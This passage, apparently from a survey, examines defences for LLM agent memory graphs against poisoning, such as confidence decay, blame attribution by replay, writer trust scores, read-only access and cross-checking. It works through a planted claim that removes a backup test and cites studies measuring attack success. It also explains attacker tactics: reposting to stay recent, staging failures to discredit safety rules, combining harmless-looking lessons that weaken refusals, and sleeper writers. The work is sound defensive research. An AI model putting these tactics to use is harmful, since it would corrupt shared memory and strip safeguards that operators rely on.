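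Experiments support the objection. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%, and to 21% in the scenarios with the most false statements. This is partly because the update formula counts a statement from such a channel as evidence that the statement is false. In the simulated news stream, half of the true claims had only one independent source, and the two-source rule rejected all of them. When 80% had only one source, the rule accepted 22% of true claims.

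Thresholds are also hard to set. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave trust scores to the memories of agents that handle health records. A threshold that was too strict blocked every entry, and one that was too loose let subtle attacks through.

One reply is that outside information need not stay at low confidence. When Louck removed the mechanism that lets confirmed outside information support an action, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%, while attacks still failed. The mechanism therefore let the system complete more tasks without weakening the defence. If there are too few independent sources, the user can still approve the action. How much work this creates for users depends on how often routine actions have two independent trusted sources, which Louck leaves for future research.

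A team can also raise the starting confidence for everything from one source. If the vendor publishes notices through an authenticated feed, those notices could enter at 0.6 and reach the planner at once. False notices from an attacker who took over the feed would do the same, so risky changes would still need a second source.

Testing the claim directly is often quicker than waiting for someone else to confirm it, but the test needs a good chance of failing if the claim is false. Suppose 95% of backups work. Restoring a labelled snapshot will succeed every time if the labels are reliable, and 95% of the time if they mean nothing. Each success therefore multiplies F's odds by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and it would take about 27 successes in a row to raise F's probability from 0.2 to 0.5. The team would learn far more by checking whether the storage system also labels snapshots that are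 known to be broken, since a single labelled one would disprove F.

Finally, the team could let low-confidence entries add precautions but not remove them. The vendor's notice could make the planner pause and ask an engineer, but F could not cancel the backup test. An attacker could abuse this rule by planting false warnings that delay repairs, so the team would need to limit how many pauses one source can cause. None of these studies tested this rule.

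## Letting confidence decay over time

An entry's starting confidence is based on what was known about its source when the entry arrived. The entry may have been false from the start, or it may become outdated later. Confidence decay lowers an entry's confidence over time unless someone confirms it again. This limits how long an unconfirmed falsehood can affect plans and forces the team to recheck the entries it relies on.

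### Decay towards zero and decay towards uncertainty

The simpler form halves an entry's confidence at regular intervals. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running long-lived agents, uses the formula

*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *c*₀ is the starting confidence, *t* is the entry's age in days and *h* is the half-life, 30 days by default. The system calculates the reduced figure each time an agent reads the entry and leaves the stored figure unchanged.

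Nous, Singh's probability-based memory, mixes the old belief with a uniform distribution instead:

*p*ₜ(*v*) = λᵗ *p*₀(*v*) + (1 − λᵗ)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of possible values, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old belief is kept each day. Every probability approaches 1/*n*, which represents complete uncertainty.

Suppose there are only two possibilities: a restore needs a backup test (confidence 0.9), or a label is enough (confidence 0.1). Suppose also that the old belief loses half its weight every 30 days.

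| Days without confirmation | "Needs a test", decaying to zero | "Needs a test", decaying to uncertainty | "Label is enough", decaying to uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With decay towards zero, an agent could mistake 0.11 for evidence that the rule is wrong, when it only means nobody has checked. Mixing avoids this, and by itself never changes which of the two beliefs is more probable. But it makes the true belief easier to overturn. A statement that triples the odds of "label is enough" raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.25 on the first day, and from 0.45 to 0.71 on day 90.

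Singh's cap on reliability would still protect T against statements from a low-scored channel. But Nous also deletes beliefs that have become too uncertain. If it deleted T, F could enter with nothing to contradict it.

### Why plain decay favours the latest writer

T enters the graph from the runbook with a confidence of 0.9. With a 30-day half-life and no confirmation, its confidence falls to 0.9 × 2⁻³ ≈ 0.11 after 90 days. If F then enters from the outside page at 0.2, it outranks T, even though the team gave the runbook 4.5 times as much confidence. A newly added F would outrank T at any point after about 65 days.

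Two entries with the same half-life keep the same ratio as they age, so F can't overtake T by sitting in the graph. It has to arrive later. The attacker therefore needs a newer claim, not a more credible one. (KEPo's invented histories exploit a similar preference for new information in language models.)

A planning threshold of 0.5 would keep F out of the plan, but T drops below it after about 25 days. The planner would then have no usable entry requiring the backup test, and might leave the test out even without an attack. When confidence in a safeguard is low, the system should therefore block the restore until someone checks the rule. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory for coding agents that similarly refuses a query if the answer depends on an outdated fact, and names the sources that have changed.

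In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) measured how a preference for recent statements affects poisoning. They simulated 480 interaction histories, some with genuine changes in a user's preferences and some with planted ones. A memory that favoured recent statements let 51.6% of the attacks affect its responses, compared with 20.0% for one that accepted updates only from the user's own channel. However, the recency-based memory followed more of the genuine changes, 85.7% compared with 74.1%.

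### What should reset the clock

The usual remedy is to count time from an entry's last confirmation. CAPTURE does this, as does the knowledge-graph model in *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026), where a new observation of the same value restarts the clock. For security, the clock should restart when a trusted, independent source confirms the entry, but not when the original writer repeats it.

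Otherwise, an attacker who reposted F every week could keep it at 0.17 or higher indefinitely (0.2 × 2^(−7/30) ≈ 0.17), while T faded because nobody restated it. Rewording F should not restart its decay either, so the system has to recognise the reworded claim as the same one and keep the date when that source first made it. Notes in which the team's own agents say a label was enough also derive from F, so they should not renew it.

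Using a fact often does not confirm that it is true. *Zengram-Lite* (2026) describes an agent memory that runs in a web browser and stores confidence and importance separately. Confirming a fact raises its confidence, contradicting it lowers its confidence, and time lowers only its importance. A rarely needed rule can therefore become less prominent without becoming less credible.

The operations team could confirm T automatically with a scheduled job that checks whether the current runbook still contains the rule. The job would need to read the runbook itself, not a copy of T elsewhere in the graph.

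Even a careful rule has limits if it considers only timing and source. Hossain and colleagues prove that for any such rule, against the attacker who best imitates genuine updates,

share of attacks accepted + share of genuine updates rejected ≥ 1 − δ

where δ measures how different the two kinds of update still look in timing and source, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinguishable). If δ is 0.3, a rule that accepts only 10% of attacks must reject at least 60% of genuine updates. In their tests, the memory that trusted only the user's channel let through 4.8% of attacks that came directly from outside content. When users unknowingly pasted an attacker's text into the conversation, this rose to 43.6%. Asking the user a question can do better than the limit because it provides new information.

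### A trust-scored memory for health records

In the health-record memory that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested, which hospital staff share, trust scores also decay with age.

A guard model first scores the agent's output for code safety, relevance and agreement with the correct answer. The memory layer then adjusts the score by checking the answer again, looking for dangerous code or suspicious phrases, and optionally rerunning the code in isolation. The final score, from 0 to 1, determines whether the system stores the output as an entry. When an agent searches the memory, the system lowers each entry's score according to its age, drops entries below a threshold, and ranks the rest by trust and similarity to the query. The researchers expected attacks to weaken as poisoned entries aged.

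The test used 101 queries designed to make the agent substitute one patient's records for another's. In each run, the same model served as both agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Entries considered for storage | 23 | 151 |
| Entries stored | 0 | 82 |
| Poisoned entries stored | 0 | 54 |
| Mean trust score of rejected entries | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Trust score of stored entries | – | 1.0 for all |

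With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected everything, including harmless entries, which left the agent without a useful memory. With Gemini, it gave 54 poisoned entries the maximum score. A simulated search with a threshold of 0.5 then filtered out none of the 82 stored entries. Both models are now old, and the scoring relied on correct answers from the dataset, which a live system would not have.

Neither run shows whether decay works. The first left no entries in memory to decay. In the second, the 54 poisoned entries and the 28 harmless ones had the same score, so decay could not have separated poisoned from harmless entries of the same age.

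Another experiment in the same study suggests that decay could help an attacker. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. When the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the rate fell to about 7%. If confidence in old genuine entries decayed until searches no longer returned them, that protection might disappear.

### Half-lives for facts, procedures and safety rules

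A single half-life suits very few graphs. In a test without attacks, Karhade simulated a graph of about 118,000 edges in which some kinds of fact typically lasted 20 days and others about eight years. The test measured how well the top five search results favoured current facts, with 1 as a perfect score. Search scored 0.274 without decay and 0.015 with a uniform half-life. Fitting half-lives to each kind of fact, its setting and its subject raised the score to 0.260, so the best version of decay only roughly matched search without it.

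Real data show similar variation. In Karhade's sample of 107 Wikipedia articles, the opening sentence typically lasted 43 days before it changed, while category labels lasted about 20 years. In nearly every group of facts, those that had already lasted a long time were less likely to change. A fixed half-life does not account for this, since it removes the same share of confidence each month from a new rule and a ten-year-old one.

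The half-life should belong to the edge rather than its nodes, as *Fortunate Recall* (2026) argues for agent memories in general. The node "test backup" could appear both in T and in an edge recording last night's test result, and those two facts age very differently. For the operations team, the settings might look like this:

| Entry | Half-life | When confidence runs low |
|---|---|---|
| Last night's backup test result | 1 day | The planner orders a new test |
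| Which server hosts a database | 30 days | An agent checks again |
| An ordinary step in a procedure | 180 days | The procedure's owner reviews it |
| A safety rule such as T | None | Does not apply: the rule stays until its owner withdraws it |
| An unconfirmed outside claim such as F | 7 days | The system archives it |

As an illustration, CAPTURE's fixed rates correspond to half-lives of about 69 days for stable preferences, 7 days for preferences tied to a project and 1.4 days for passing goals. CAPTURE also hides suspicious claims from the agent and deletes them if they aren't confirmed within about 14 days. When Hossain and colleagues let the system learn the three rates from data, the rates converged and the system followed fewer genuine updates.

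T doesn't need a half-life if the system monitors its source. *EA-Graph* marks a fact as stale when its source changes, which works well for a runbook that the team controls. This would not limit F, because the attacker can leave the outside page unchanged, so claims from outside sources still need a half-life.

An attacker might also manipulate the half-lives. If the system chose them from an entry's wording, the attacker could word F as permanent policy. If the system learned them from how often values change, as Karhade's does, the attacker could post a stream of conflicting claims about backup tests and perhaps shorten T's half-life. The team should set half-lives by source and type of edge, and exclude untrusted entries from any data the system learns them from.

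### Attacks that wait

Some attacks stay inactive until the user makes a related request. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent email assistants messages with false information. A colleague's supposed new address, for example, had no effect until the user asked for an email to that colleague. About 98% of the attacks got into memory, and about 60% later changed what the agent did.

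Decay can limit how long such an entry can wait. An entry with confidence *c* and a half-life of *h* days stays above a threshold θ for *h* × log₂(*c*/θ) days. If F had gained enough confirmations to reach 0.87, it would stay above 0.5 for 24 days with a 30-day half-life. A 15-day half-life would cut this to 12 days, but the team would also have to recheck its true entries twice as often. Even with the 30-day half-life, a graph with 1,000 entries like T would need about 40 checks a day.

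Without a defence, short delays do little to weaken an attack. In Louck's tests, attacks on undefended agents still succeeded 51% to 61% of the time with up to eight sessions between planting and use. Louck's defence, TMA-NM, stopped every attack at every delay. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) tested delays of up to six conversation turns. A graph-based memory retrieved the planted entry almost every time, and attacks on another memory succeeded more often after the longest delay than with no delay. The study concludes that defenders should filter entries before storage instead of relying on their age. Both experiments varied the delay rather than the rate of decay, so they don't show what a half-life of days or weeks would do.

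### Whether decay itself stops attacks

None of these studies shows how much decay alone lowers the attack success rate. Singh acknowledges that the LoCoMo tests never triggered Nous's decay and so provide no evidence for or against it. CAPTURE's resistance to poisoning came mostly from source labels and a trained model that evaluates each update. Separate decay rates mainly helped it follow genuine changes.

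DREAM, a defence that Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, gives decay a larger role. It adds a little random noise to each memory's embedding and treats memories that respond unusually as suspicious. In each maintenance cycle, a memory that is suspicious or has not proved useful loses weight at the rate

λᵢ = λ₀ (1 + *k* *s*ᵢ)(1 − *c*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the memory's suspicion score, *c*ᵢ its record of usefulness, λ₀ the basic rate and *k* the extra effect of suspicion. With λ₀ at 0.4 and *k* at 10, a memory with no record of usefulness keeps 67% of its weight per cycle if it looks normal, but only about 1% if it looks as suspicious as possible.

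On a health-record agent running GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM cut AgentPoison's attack success rate from 100% to about 2%. Setting *k* to 0, which removes the effect of suspicion but keeps ordinary decay, lowered accuracy from 85% to 66%. The paper's discussion of that run covers accuracy but not attack success. DREAM could be risky for emergency procedures, because a true rule that agents rarely use has little chance to prove useful. At the basic rate, such a rule would lose 86% of its weight in five cycles.

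*Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) ties decay to use instead of time. A memory loses weight when the system considers it for a task but doesn't select it. In tests where 409 of the 1,118 entries were poisoned, attacks compromised 42% of the important reasoning steps, a smaller share than in a version without the scoring. But that version also lacked the ranking of task branches, and the scores depended partly on whether actions had succeeded, so the improvement can't be credited to decay alone.

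A direct test would plant F in copies of the same graph, simulate several months of work, and vary only the decay rule: no decay, a plain half-life, or a half-life that resets after trusted confirmation. It would need to count how often F causes the backup test to be removed and how often T fades without an attack.

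## Lowering the weight of entries that led to failure

Decay lowers an entry's confidence because time has passed. Outcome-based down-weighting lowers it because agents acted on the entry and something went wrong. If restores keep failing after the planner has followed F, which lets a snapshot label replace the backup test, F should lose confidence until the planner stops using it. The process is a loop:

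1. The system logs which entries each plan used.
2. A test, a monitor or a person reports whether the plan worked.
3. If it failed, the system decides which entries to blame.
4. The system updates the confidence of the entries involved.
5. The team repeats the task on a copy of the live system to see whether the failure has gone.

### Counting successes and failures

The basic update rule is the share of an entry's uses that ended well:

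confidence = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

where *s* is the number of successes and *f* the number of failures. A new entry has no record, so a system can add a few imaginary results at the start. One imaginary success and four imaginary failures, for example, would give F the 0.2 that an unknown web page received earlier. The following example leaves them out to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the planner has followed F in ten restores, of which seven worked and three failed. F's confidence is 0.70, above the planning threshold of 0.5. If the system attributes each further failure entirely to F, five more failures bring F's confidence below the threshold (7/15 ≈ 0.47). If each plan used five entries and the system splits the blame evenly, each failure adds 0.2 to F's failure count *f*, and it takes 21 more failures to bring F below the threshold (7/14.2 ≈ 0.49). The four other entries also lose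 confidence, although they did not cause the failures.

Both figures assume that F has no successes in the meantime. If nearly all backups work, F might do harm in only 1% of its uses. After 100 more restores, 99 of them successful, its confidence would then be 106/110, or 0.96, and in the long run it would approach 0.99. Under this rule, an entry's confidence settles below 0.5 only if the entry does harm in more than half of its uses.

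The team could give serious failures more weight. For the confidence of an entry that does harm 1% of the time to settle below 0.5, one failure has to outweigh 99 successes. That weight may be reasonable for a failure like overwriting live data with a broken backup, but it also means that one wrongly blamed failure can badly damage a true entry's score. If a failure with a weight of 100 were wrongly blamed on an entry with 100 successes, that entry's confidence would fall from 1 to 0.5. After a serious failure, the team would do better to suspend the suspect entries and investigate than to rely on a formula.

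The count also doesn't compare plans that use F with plans that don't. If 95% of backups work, restores that skip the test succeed 95% of the time, and F looks excellent. But restores that include the test might almost never fail, because the team replaces a broken backup before using it. The system should evaluate F by the difference between the two success rates, which it could estimate by withholding F from a random share of plans.

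### Finding the entry to blame

Blaming everything a planner read equally is slow because most of it has nothing to do with the failure. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more exact method. It returns to the point just before the agent acted, neutralises one retrieved memory, and lets the agent continue. A language model neutralises the memory by removing the suspected instruction or association and leaving the harmless facts in place. If the agent then no longer takes the harmful action, that memory probably caused it.

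In their example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One is harmless, but a content filter would flag it because it has unusual wording and closely matches the query. Another looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the routine-looking one stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

The operations team could do the same on a copy of its system after a failed restore. If the team neutralised F, the planner would follow T, test the backup and find it broken. If the team neutralised T instead, the planner would still skip the test. F would therefore receive all the blame, and five failures would be enough, compared with 21 when the blame is split evenly.

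Replays take a lot of compute because each retrieved memory needs its own replay of the rest of the task. Model outputs also vary from run to run, so Pan and colleagues repeat each replay and take a majority vote. With five memories and three runs each, a single action requires 15 altered replays, so Pan and colleagues run them offline. For each memory, the replays show whether the action changed, whether an attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether the task recovered. A separate model learns from these results to estimate each memory's risk before the agent acts, without any replay.

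Neutralising one entry at a time can miss a falsehood that the graph stores in two entries. For example, after a few lucky restores, an agent may have saved the lesson that checking the label was enough. If the team neutralises only F or only the lesson, the other still leads the plan to omit the test, so neither entry seems to matter. Provenance helps because the team can also use it to remove everything derived from one source in a single replay.

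Removing records from the planner's input can't reveal that a relevant one was missing. If an attacker's edge has pushed the runbook section out of the search results, every record the planner read is true, and the team may wrongly blame the guide to rebuilding test servers. To find this kind of fault, the team has to add the missing section and see whether the plan improves. The log should therefore include the edges that influenced the search as well as the records it returned.

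Replays can also trace a failure to an agent. Pan and colleagues describe two earlier methods, Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow, that alter individual steps of a failed run. In the restore example, correcting any one of the executor's command, the planner's plan or the reading agent's note would have prevented the damage. Correcting the note is the most useful, because it also protects later plans.

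This approach depends on a log that hasn't been tampered with, since an attacker who can edit the log can shift the blame to other entries. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues found few reports of logs that reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain of records from evidence to action.

### Procedural graphs that edit themselves

Lu and colleagues apply a similar loop to graphs of procedures, but their system edits the graph instead of lowering weights. An agent first runs a batch of training tasks with the current graph. A language model called the refiner compares the runs that scored well with those that scored badly, and proposes nodes and edges to add or delete. To change the advice on an edge, it deletes the edge and adds it again with new text. The system then tries the edited graph on held-out tasks, which played no part in the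 edits, and accepts it only if

score(edited graph) ≥ score(current graph)

The system also keeps rejected edits, and the refiner reads them before its next proposal so that it doesn't repeat them.

This loop repaired the hand-designed graph that had cut success on conversation tasks to 58.9%. A single revision lowered success further, to 53.6%, but repeated revisions, with fresh runs and a held-out test each time, raised it to 92.9%. Lu and colleagues also ran ten rounds on a simulation in which an agent manages a company's finances through several crises. The first accepted edit raised the company's survival rate on held-out runs from 0% to 45%, and the second raised it to 80%. The system accepted no edits in rounds three to six. On separate test runs, the company survived 85% of the time with the final graph, compared with 0% when the agent had no graph.

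Each set contained only 20 runs, so a single run accounted for five percentage points. Lu and colleagues caution that individual decisions to accept or reject an edit depended on one or two runs.

The experiments included no attacker, but one could exploit the acceptance rule because it accepts edits that make no measurable difference. Suppose restores guided by F are quick and usually succeed, so the refiner proposes deleting the backup test. If 5% of backups are broken, a held-out set of 20 restores has a 36% chance of containing no broken backup (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), in which case the edit would pass. The team should therefore choose the held-out tasks itself and include at least one case for every safeguard in the graph, such as a labelled snapshot known to be broken.

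### Why usefulness alone keeps poisoned entries

An attacker can write an entry that helps most of the time. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, measured how such entries fare in CURATOR, a memory manager for agents that run on small devices. CURATOR decides which experiences to keep, which to share with other agents and which to accept from them, using one score:

score = (value − λ × harm) / size

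Value depends on how likely the agent is to retrieve the entry, how much the entry helps, and how compactly it is stored. Harm has two parts, one for entries that are too specific or too far from current tasks and one for doubtful provenance. The constant λ sets the weight given to harm.

The researchers planted four poisoned entries per run in a text memory, with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, as the planner.

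| What the score includes | Attack success rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No score: keep everything | 75% | 52.8% |
| Value only | 79% | 55.7% |
| Value and harm, without provenance | 75% | 60.4% |
| The full score | 0% | 60.5% |

Scoring entries by usefulness alone gave no protection. Removing provenance barely changed accuracy, so a team that watched only accuracy would not have noticed the missing defence. With provenance, the attack success rate stayed at zero with two to fifteen poisoned entries. On real hardware, where two robot arms and a hub shared what they learned, the rate was 2% to 3% when the receiving agents checked provenance and 62% to 64% when they did not. An attacker who forged an entry's origin had a 30% success rate with fifteen entries.

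CURATOR judges an entry helpful if the agent's repeated answers agree more with one another when the entry is present. It does not observe whether tasks succeed. An agent misled by F could also answer consistently, so agreement is a weaker signal than a failed restore. Counting actual outcomes would still have the same problem with an entry that usually works.

The zero also depends on what the attacks looked like. The provenance part of the score is based on an entry's origin, how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and whether it resembles an injected instruction. Wu and colleagues explain that an honest insight from another agent gets in despite its external origin because it scores low on the other two measures. F contains no instruction and has no history when it arrives, so it might get in the same way.

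A stricter combination would apply Singh's cap by source to the count, so that no run of successes could lift an entry above the ceiling for its origin:

confidence = min(ceiling for the origin, *s* / (*s* + *f*))

With a ceiling of 0.2, F's seven successes would never have raised its weight to 0.70. Failures could still lower the weight, and independent confirmation from a trusted source could raise the ceiling. The ceiling would also limit the effect of forged records of success, such as those *MemoryGraft* planted through ordinary documentation.

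### Scoring the writer

A system can also keep the count for each writer, so that one bad entry counts against that writer's other entries. *SuperLocalMemory* describes a shared memory that gives every agent a trust score of α/(α + β), where α grows with good behaviour and β with bad. In its test, agents began with α = 2 and β = 1, a score of 0.667. The system blocks an agent from writing or deleting once the agent's score falls below 0.3.

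The test simulated 200 operations per agent. Honest agents ended with scores of about 0.95, and an agent that wrote poisoned entries throughout ended at 0.05. A sleeper agent behaved well for 100 operations and then injected contradictory content for the next 100. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, just under the limit.

That result depends on counting bad behaviour more heavily than good, which *SuperLocalMemory* does deliberately. With equal weights, the sleeper would have scored 102/203, or about 0.50, and could still have written to the graph. Even with the heavier weights, if each bad operation added the same amount to β, the score would have fallen below the 0.3 limit only after about 77 of them. An attacker needs only one write to add a false edge, and blocking the agent afterwards does not remove that edge. A new account also starts at 0.667, well above the limit.

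The simulation also supplied the signals that distinguished good behaviour from bad. In practice, someone has to notice that F is false before its writer loses any trust. The system then has to lower its trust in the right writer, which for F is the web page and not the reading agent that copied it.

A writer's score is most useful when the writer contributes often and its errors are discovered. After a failure, the team can also use the scores to search for the cause, starting by replaying the plan without the least reliable writer's entries.

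### Rare triggers and delayed harm

An entry with a trigger, such as a passage planted by BadRAG, produces few failures to count. If one query in 10,000 contains the trigger, it takes about 50,000 queries to see five failures. Meanwhile, harmless retrievals can improve the entry's record. At the best retrieval rates in BadRAG's tests, such a passage would be the top result for about 21 ordinary queries for every triggered one. If those 21 answers were acceptable, its score would be about 0.95.

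Separate counts for different kinds of task help when the team can guess which differences matter. For example, F's record on test servers would no longer improve its record on live services. Separate counts don't help with a secret phrase, because nobody knows to count the tasks containing it separately. Replaying a single failure is more informative, because it can connect the entry to the harm without waiting for an average to change.

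Harm may also come long after the agent reads the entry. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) planted false memories about users through documents and web pages. These memories could lie dormant across several conversations. Once stored, they led to the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tracks the effects of one poisoned tool result through up to 60 sessions.

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied how such attacks develop in 2,614 simulated runs, which one of them describes in a 2026 article from The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff. Attacks that drifted slowly or waited for a trigger could pass checks of individual steps and become visible only in later interactions. Some agents' behaviour looked worrying at one stage and more normal at the next, before the attack took effect. The article gives no detection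 rates, but the pattern suggests that a few quiet sessions are not enough to clear an entry.

The operations team should therefore treat a restore as a provisional success until someone has checked the data. If an engineer finds corruption a month later, the system should change that success to a failure in the old record, so that F's 7 successes and 3 failures become 6 and 4. It can do this only if it has kept the log of what the planner read. It should also reconsider any entries that gained confidence from that restore.

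### Failures that nobody observes

Some failures are never counted because nobody notices them. A customer may accept a wrong answer, or the team may never open a restored file that was damaged. Skipping the backup test before a restore is a mistake whether or not the backup is good, but judged by outcome, it is a failure only when the backup is bad.

The team can count an unsafe procedure as a failure even when the result is good. A program would search the action log for restores that were not preceded by a backup test and record each one as a failure against the entries the plan relied on. F would then receive a failure every time the planner followed it, even if the restore worked. The program needs a list of required steps that the graph's writers cannot change, because otherwise F could be used to justify skipping the test.

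The order of actions can reveal other attacks too. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that make visible calls to a memory tool to look up where to send information. Successful attacks had to make the agent recall a fact from memory before it sent an email, which left a recognisable sequence in the log. F removes a step instead of adding one, so a monitor for the operations team would have to look for the missing step.

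The team could catch some of what remains by testing a random sample of the snapshots whose labels supposedly made testing unnecessary. If 5% are broken, auditing 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one broken snapshot, which would disprove F.

### Entries that are harmful only together

An attack can also spread its effect over several entries, none of which is false or dangerous by itself. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that turn completed tasks into reusable lessons. Its attack, EvoBreak, leads an agent to save lessons that each look harmless but together make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. With GPT-5-mini, EvoBreak succeeded in 78% to 86% of tests, compared with 50% to 61% for the best of five other attacks. *MemIncept* also combines records that look benign.

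Suppose one entry correctly states that labelled snapshots have passed an integrity check. Another states that snapshots that pass this check need no further test, which is true for disposable test servers. Together, they can lead the planner to skip the test on a live service. Checking entries one by one misses such combinations, and counting each entry's successes and failures does little better, because each has a long record of harmless uses.

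Replays can detect the combination if they vary two entries at a time. Let *L* be the failure rate with the entries in brackets present, and ∅ mean that neither is. The extra harm from having both is

*I*(*a*, *b*) = *L*(*a*, *b*) − *L*(*a*) − *L*(*b*) + *L*(∅)

If the restore fails only when both entries are present, *I* is 1. Testing every pair is manageable for five retrieved entries, which make ten pairs, but a graph of 1,000 entries makes almost 500,000, so the team can test only pairs that appeared together in a failed plan. Larger combinations need even more replays. The right repair here would be to limit the second entry to test servers, because lowering the confidence of both would make the system trust two statements less even though each is correct in the right context.

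### Failures staged to discredit true entries

If failures lower confidence in an entry, an attacker can discredit the entry by causing failures. Someone who wants to remove T could make the backup test time out whenever the team runs it. Restores that follow T would then fail while those that follow F would succeed, so the count would favour F.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) demonstrates a related attack on a defence that writes its own security rules after observing harm. A real harmful run leads the defence to write a rule that keeps blocking the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. The attacker doesn't touch the defence's memory. Checking that the failure really happened would not have helped, because the failure was genuine and the error was in the rule the defence derived from it.

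A replay in a clean environment would catch the simpler version. If T's restore succeeds once the team has removed the interference, T wasn't at fault. The system can also record who reported each failure and limit how much one reporter can lower confidence, for the same reason that copies of a web page should count once. It should test each new rule it learns from a failure on ordinary tasks as well as on the attack, since a rule that blocks everything would pass a test of attacks alone.

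For a safety rule such as T, the team could have failures trigger a review instead of lowering the rule's confidence. The runbook's owners would then decide whether to repair the test or change the rule. An attacker could still waste the owners' time by staging failures, but could not remove the safeguard that way.

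## Access control, cross-checking and tests of whole systems

Lowering F's confidence after a failed restore helps only once F has done damage. The team could act earlier by removing write access from agents that don't need it, or by making the planner check a claim against a second source. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues examined both defences, and several easier ones, on the code graph whose false records every tested model had accepted as true.

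### Removing write access

Making the agents' shared database session read-only stops an attacker from writing to the graph through it, whichever model the agents run on. This usually takes one change to the database connection. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues give no trial figures, but their argument rests on how the database works, so a trial is hardly needed.

Read-only access for agents leaves other routes into the graph open, such as the data import process, administrators' accounts or a compromised supplier. It also stops agents from recording what they learn. As a middle ground, the operations team could let the reading agent write and limit the planner and executor to reading. An attacker who took over the planner could then no longer plant an edge, but F would still get in through the reading agent's notes.

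For write routes that stay open, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend logging every write with its time, session and account. A monitor could then flag a node created in an interactive session when nodes normally come from a scheduled import, or a change to a field such as "reviewed by" outside known repair work. The log helps only after a write has happened, so how long a false entry stays in use depends on how often someone checks the log.

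### Checking a second source

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested cross-checking against the invented cleaning function by giving three models a second tool, which searched the source code and reported that it could not find the function. They ran ten trials per model.

| Model | Valid trials | Accepted the claim | Reported a contradiction | Rejected the claim | Mixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
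| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Acceptance fell from 100% with the graph alone to between 0% and 25%. The drop is too large to be chance, but the true rates are uncertain because there were so few trials. No acceptances in ten trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, and two in eight with a rate from 3% to 65%.

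The second tool worked because it contradicted the graph directly. A function that isn't in the source code doesn't exist, whereas it was only missing from the team's task records, and the agent explained that absence away. A second source is therefore most useful if it would have to contain the disputed item if that item existed. For F, that could be the storage system itself or the current runbook, which should include any exception to the backup test.

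An attacker could poison both sources. For the code graph, this would mean getting a fake source file past code review as well as writing to the database, which is much harder than writing to the database alone. The second tool in the experiment gave a clear answer, and nobody has measured what happens when the second source is vague or out of date.

### Showing the graph's history

Another defence gives agents an earlier copy of the relevant records alongside the current ones. This helped against new nodes. When a cleaning function was missing from the earlier copy, the agents recognised that someone had added it recently and treated it as suspicious.

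Comparing the graph with an earlier copy did not help when the attacker changed the properties of a genuine node. The earlier copy showed a database function with no protection against SQL injection and no reviewer, while the current one showed it as protected and reviewed by the security team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the false claim in all 30 trials, and GPT-5-mini in 28 of 29. The models took the change for an ordinary repair, and a genuine repair would have looked the same.

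Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest checking such changes against other systems, for example by looking for the code change that should accompany the repair, but they have not tested this. The operations team could do the same with its own graph by requiring a matching runbook revision for any change to a safety rule.

### Warnings and doubt

Standing instructions to verify every tool response, or to treat outside data as possibly compromised, had no measurable effect. The models referred to the instruction in their reasoning but still accepted the false records.

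Questioning the model after it had answered worked better, but only when the question named the false node. In the first version, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked whether an attacker might have inserted that particular function. In the second, they asked only whether any of the evidence might be unreliable. Each version had 30 trials per model, and the figures for the first version come from trials with a real tool.

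| Model | Named question: attacks caught | General question: attacks caught | General question: false alarms on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The general question is useless despite its high catch rate, because an alarm does not change the odds that a record is false. An alarm multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and that ratio is 1 for every model here.

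The named question requires the defender to suspect the right node already. It may also raise false alarms about genuine nodes, since Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report a false-alarm rate only for the general question. The tool in these trials also returned the same records whatever the agent asked, which a model that had just been told to reconsider may have treated as odd. When the researchers pasted the data in as text instead, GPT-5-mini caught 43% of attacks and Gemini 27%.

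### Pruning the retrieved graph, or training the reader

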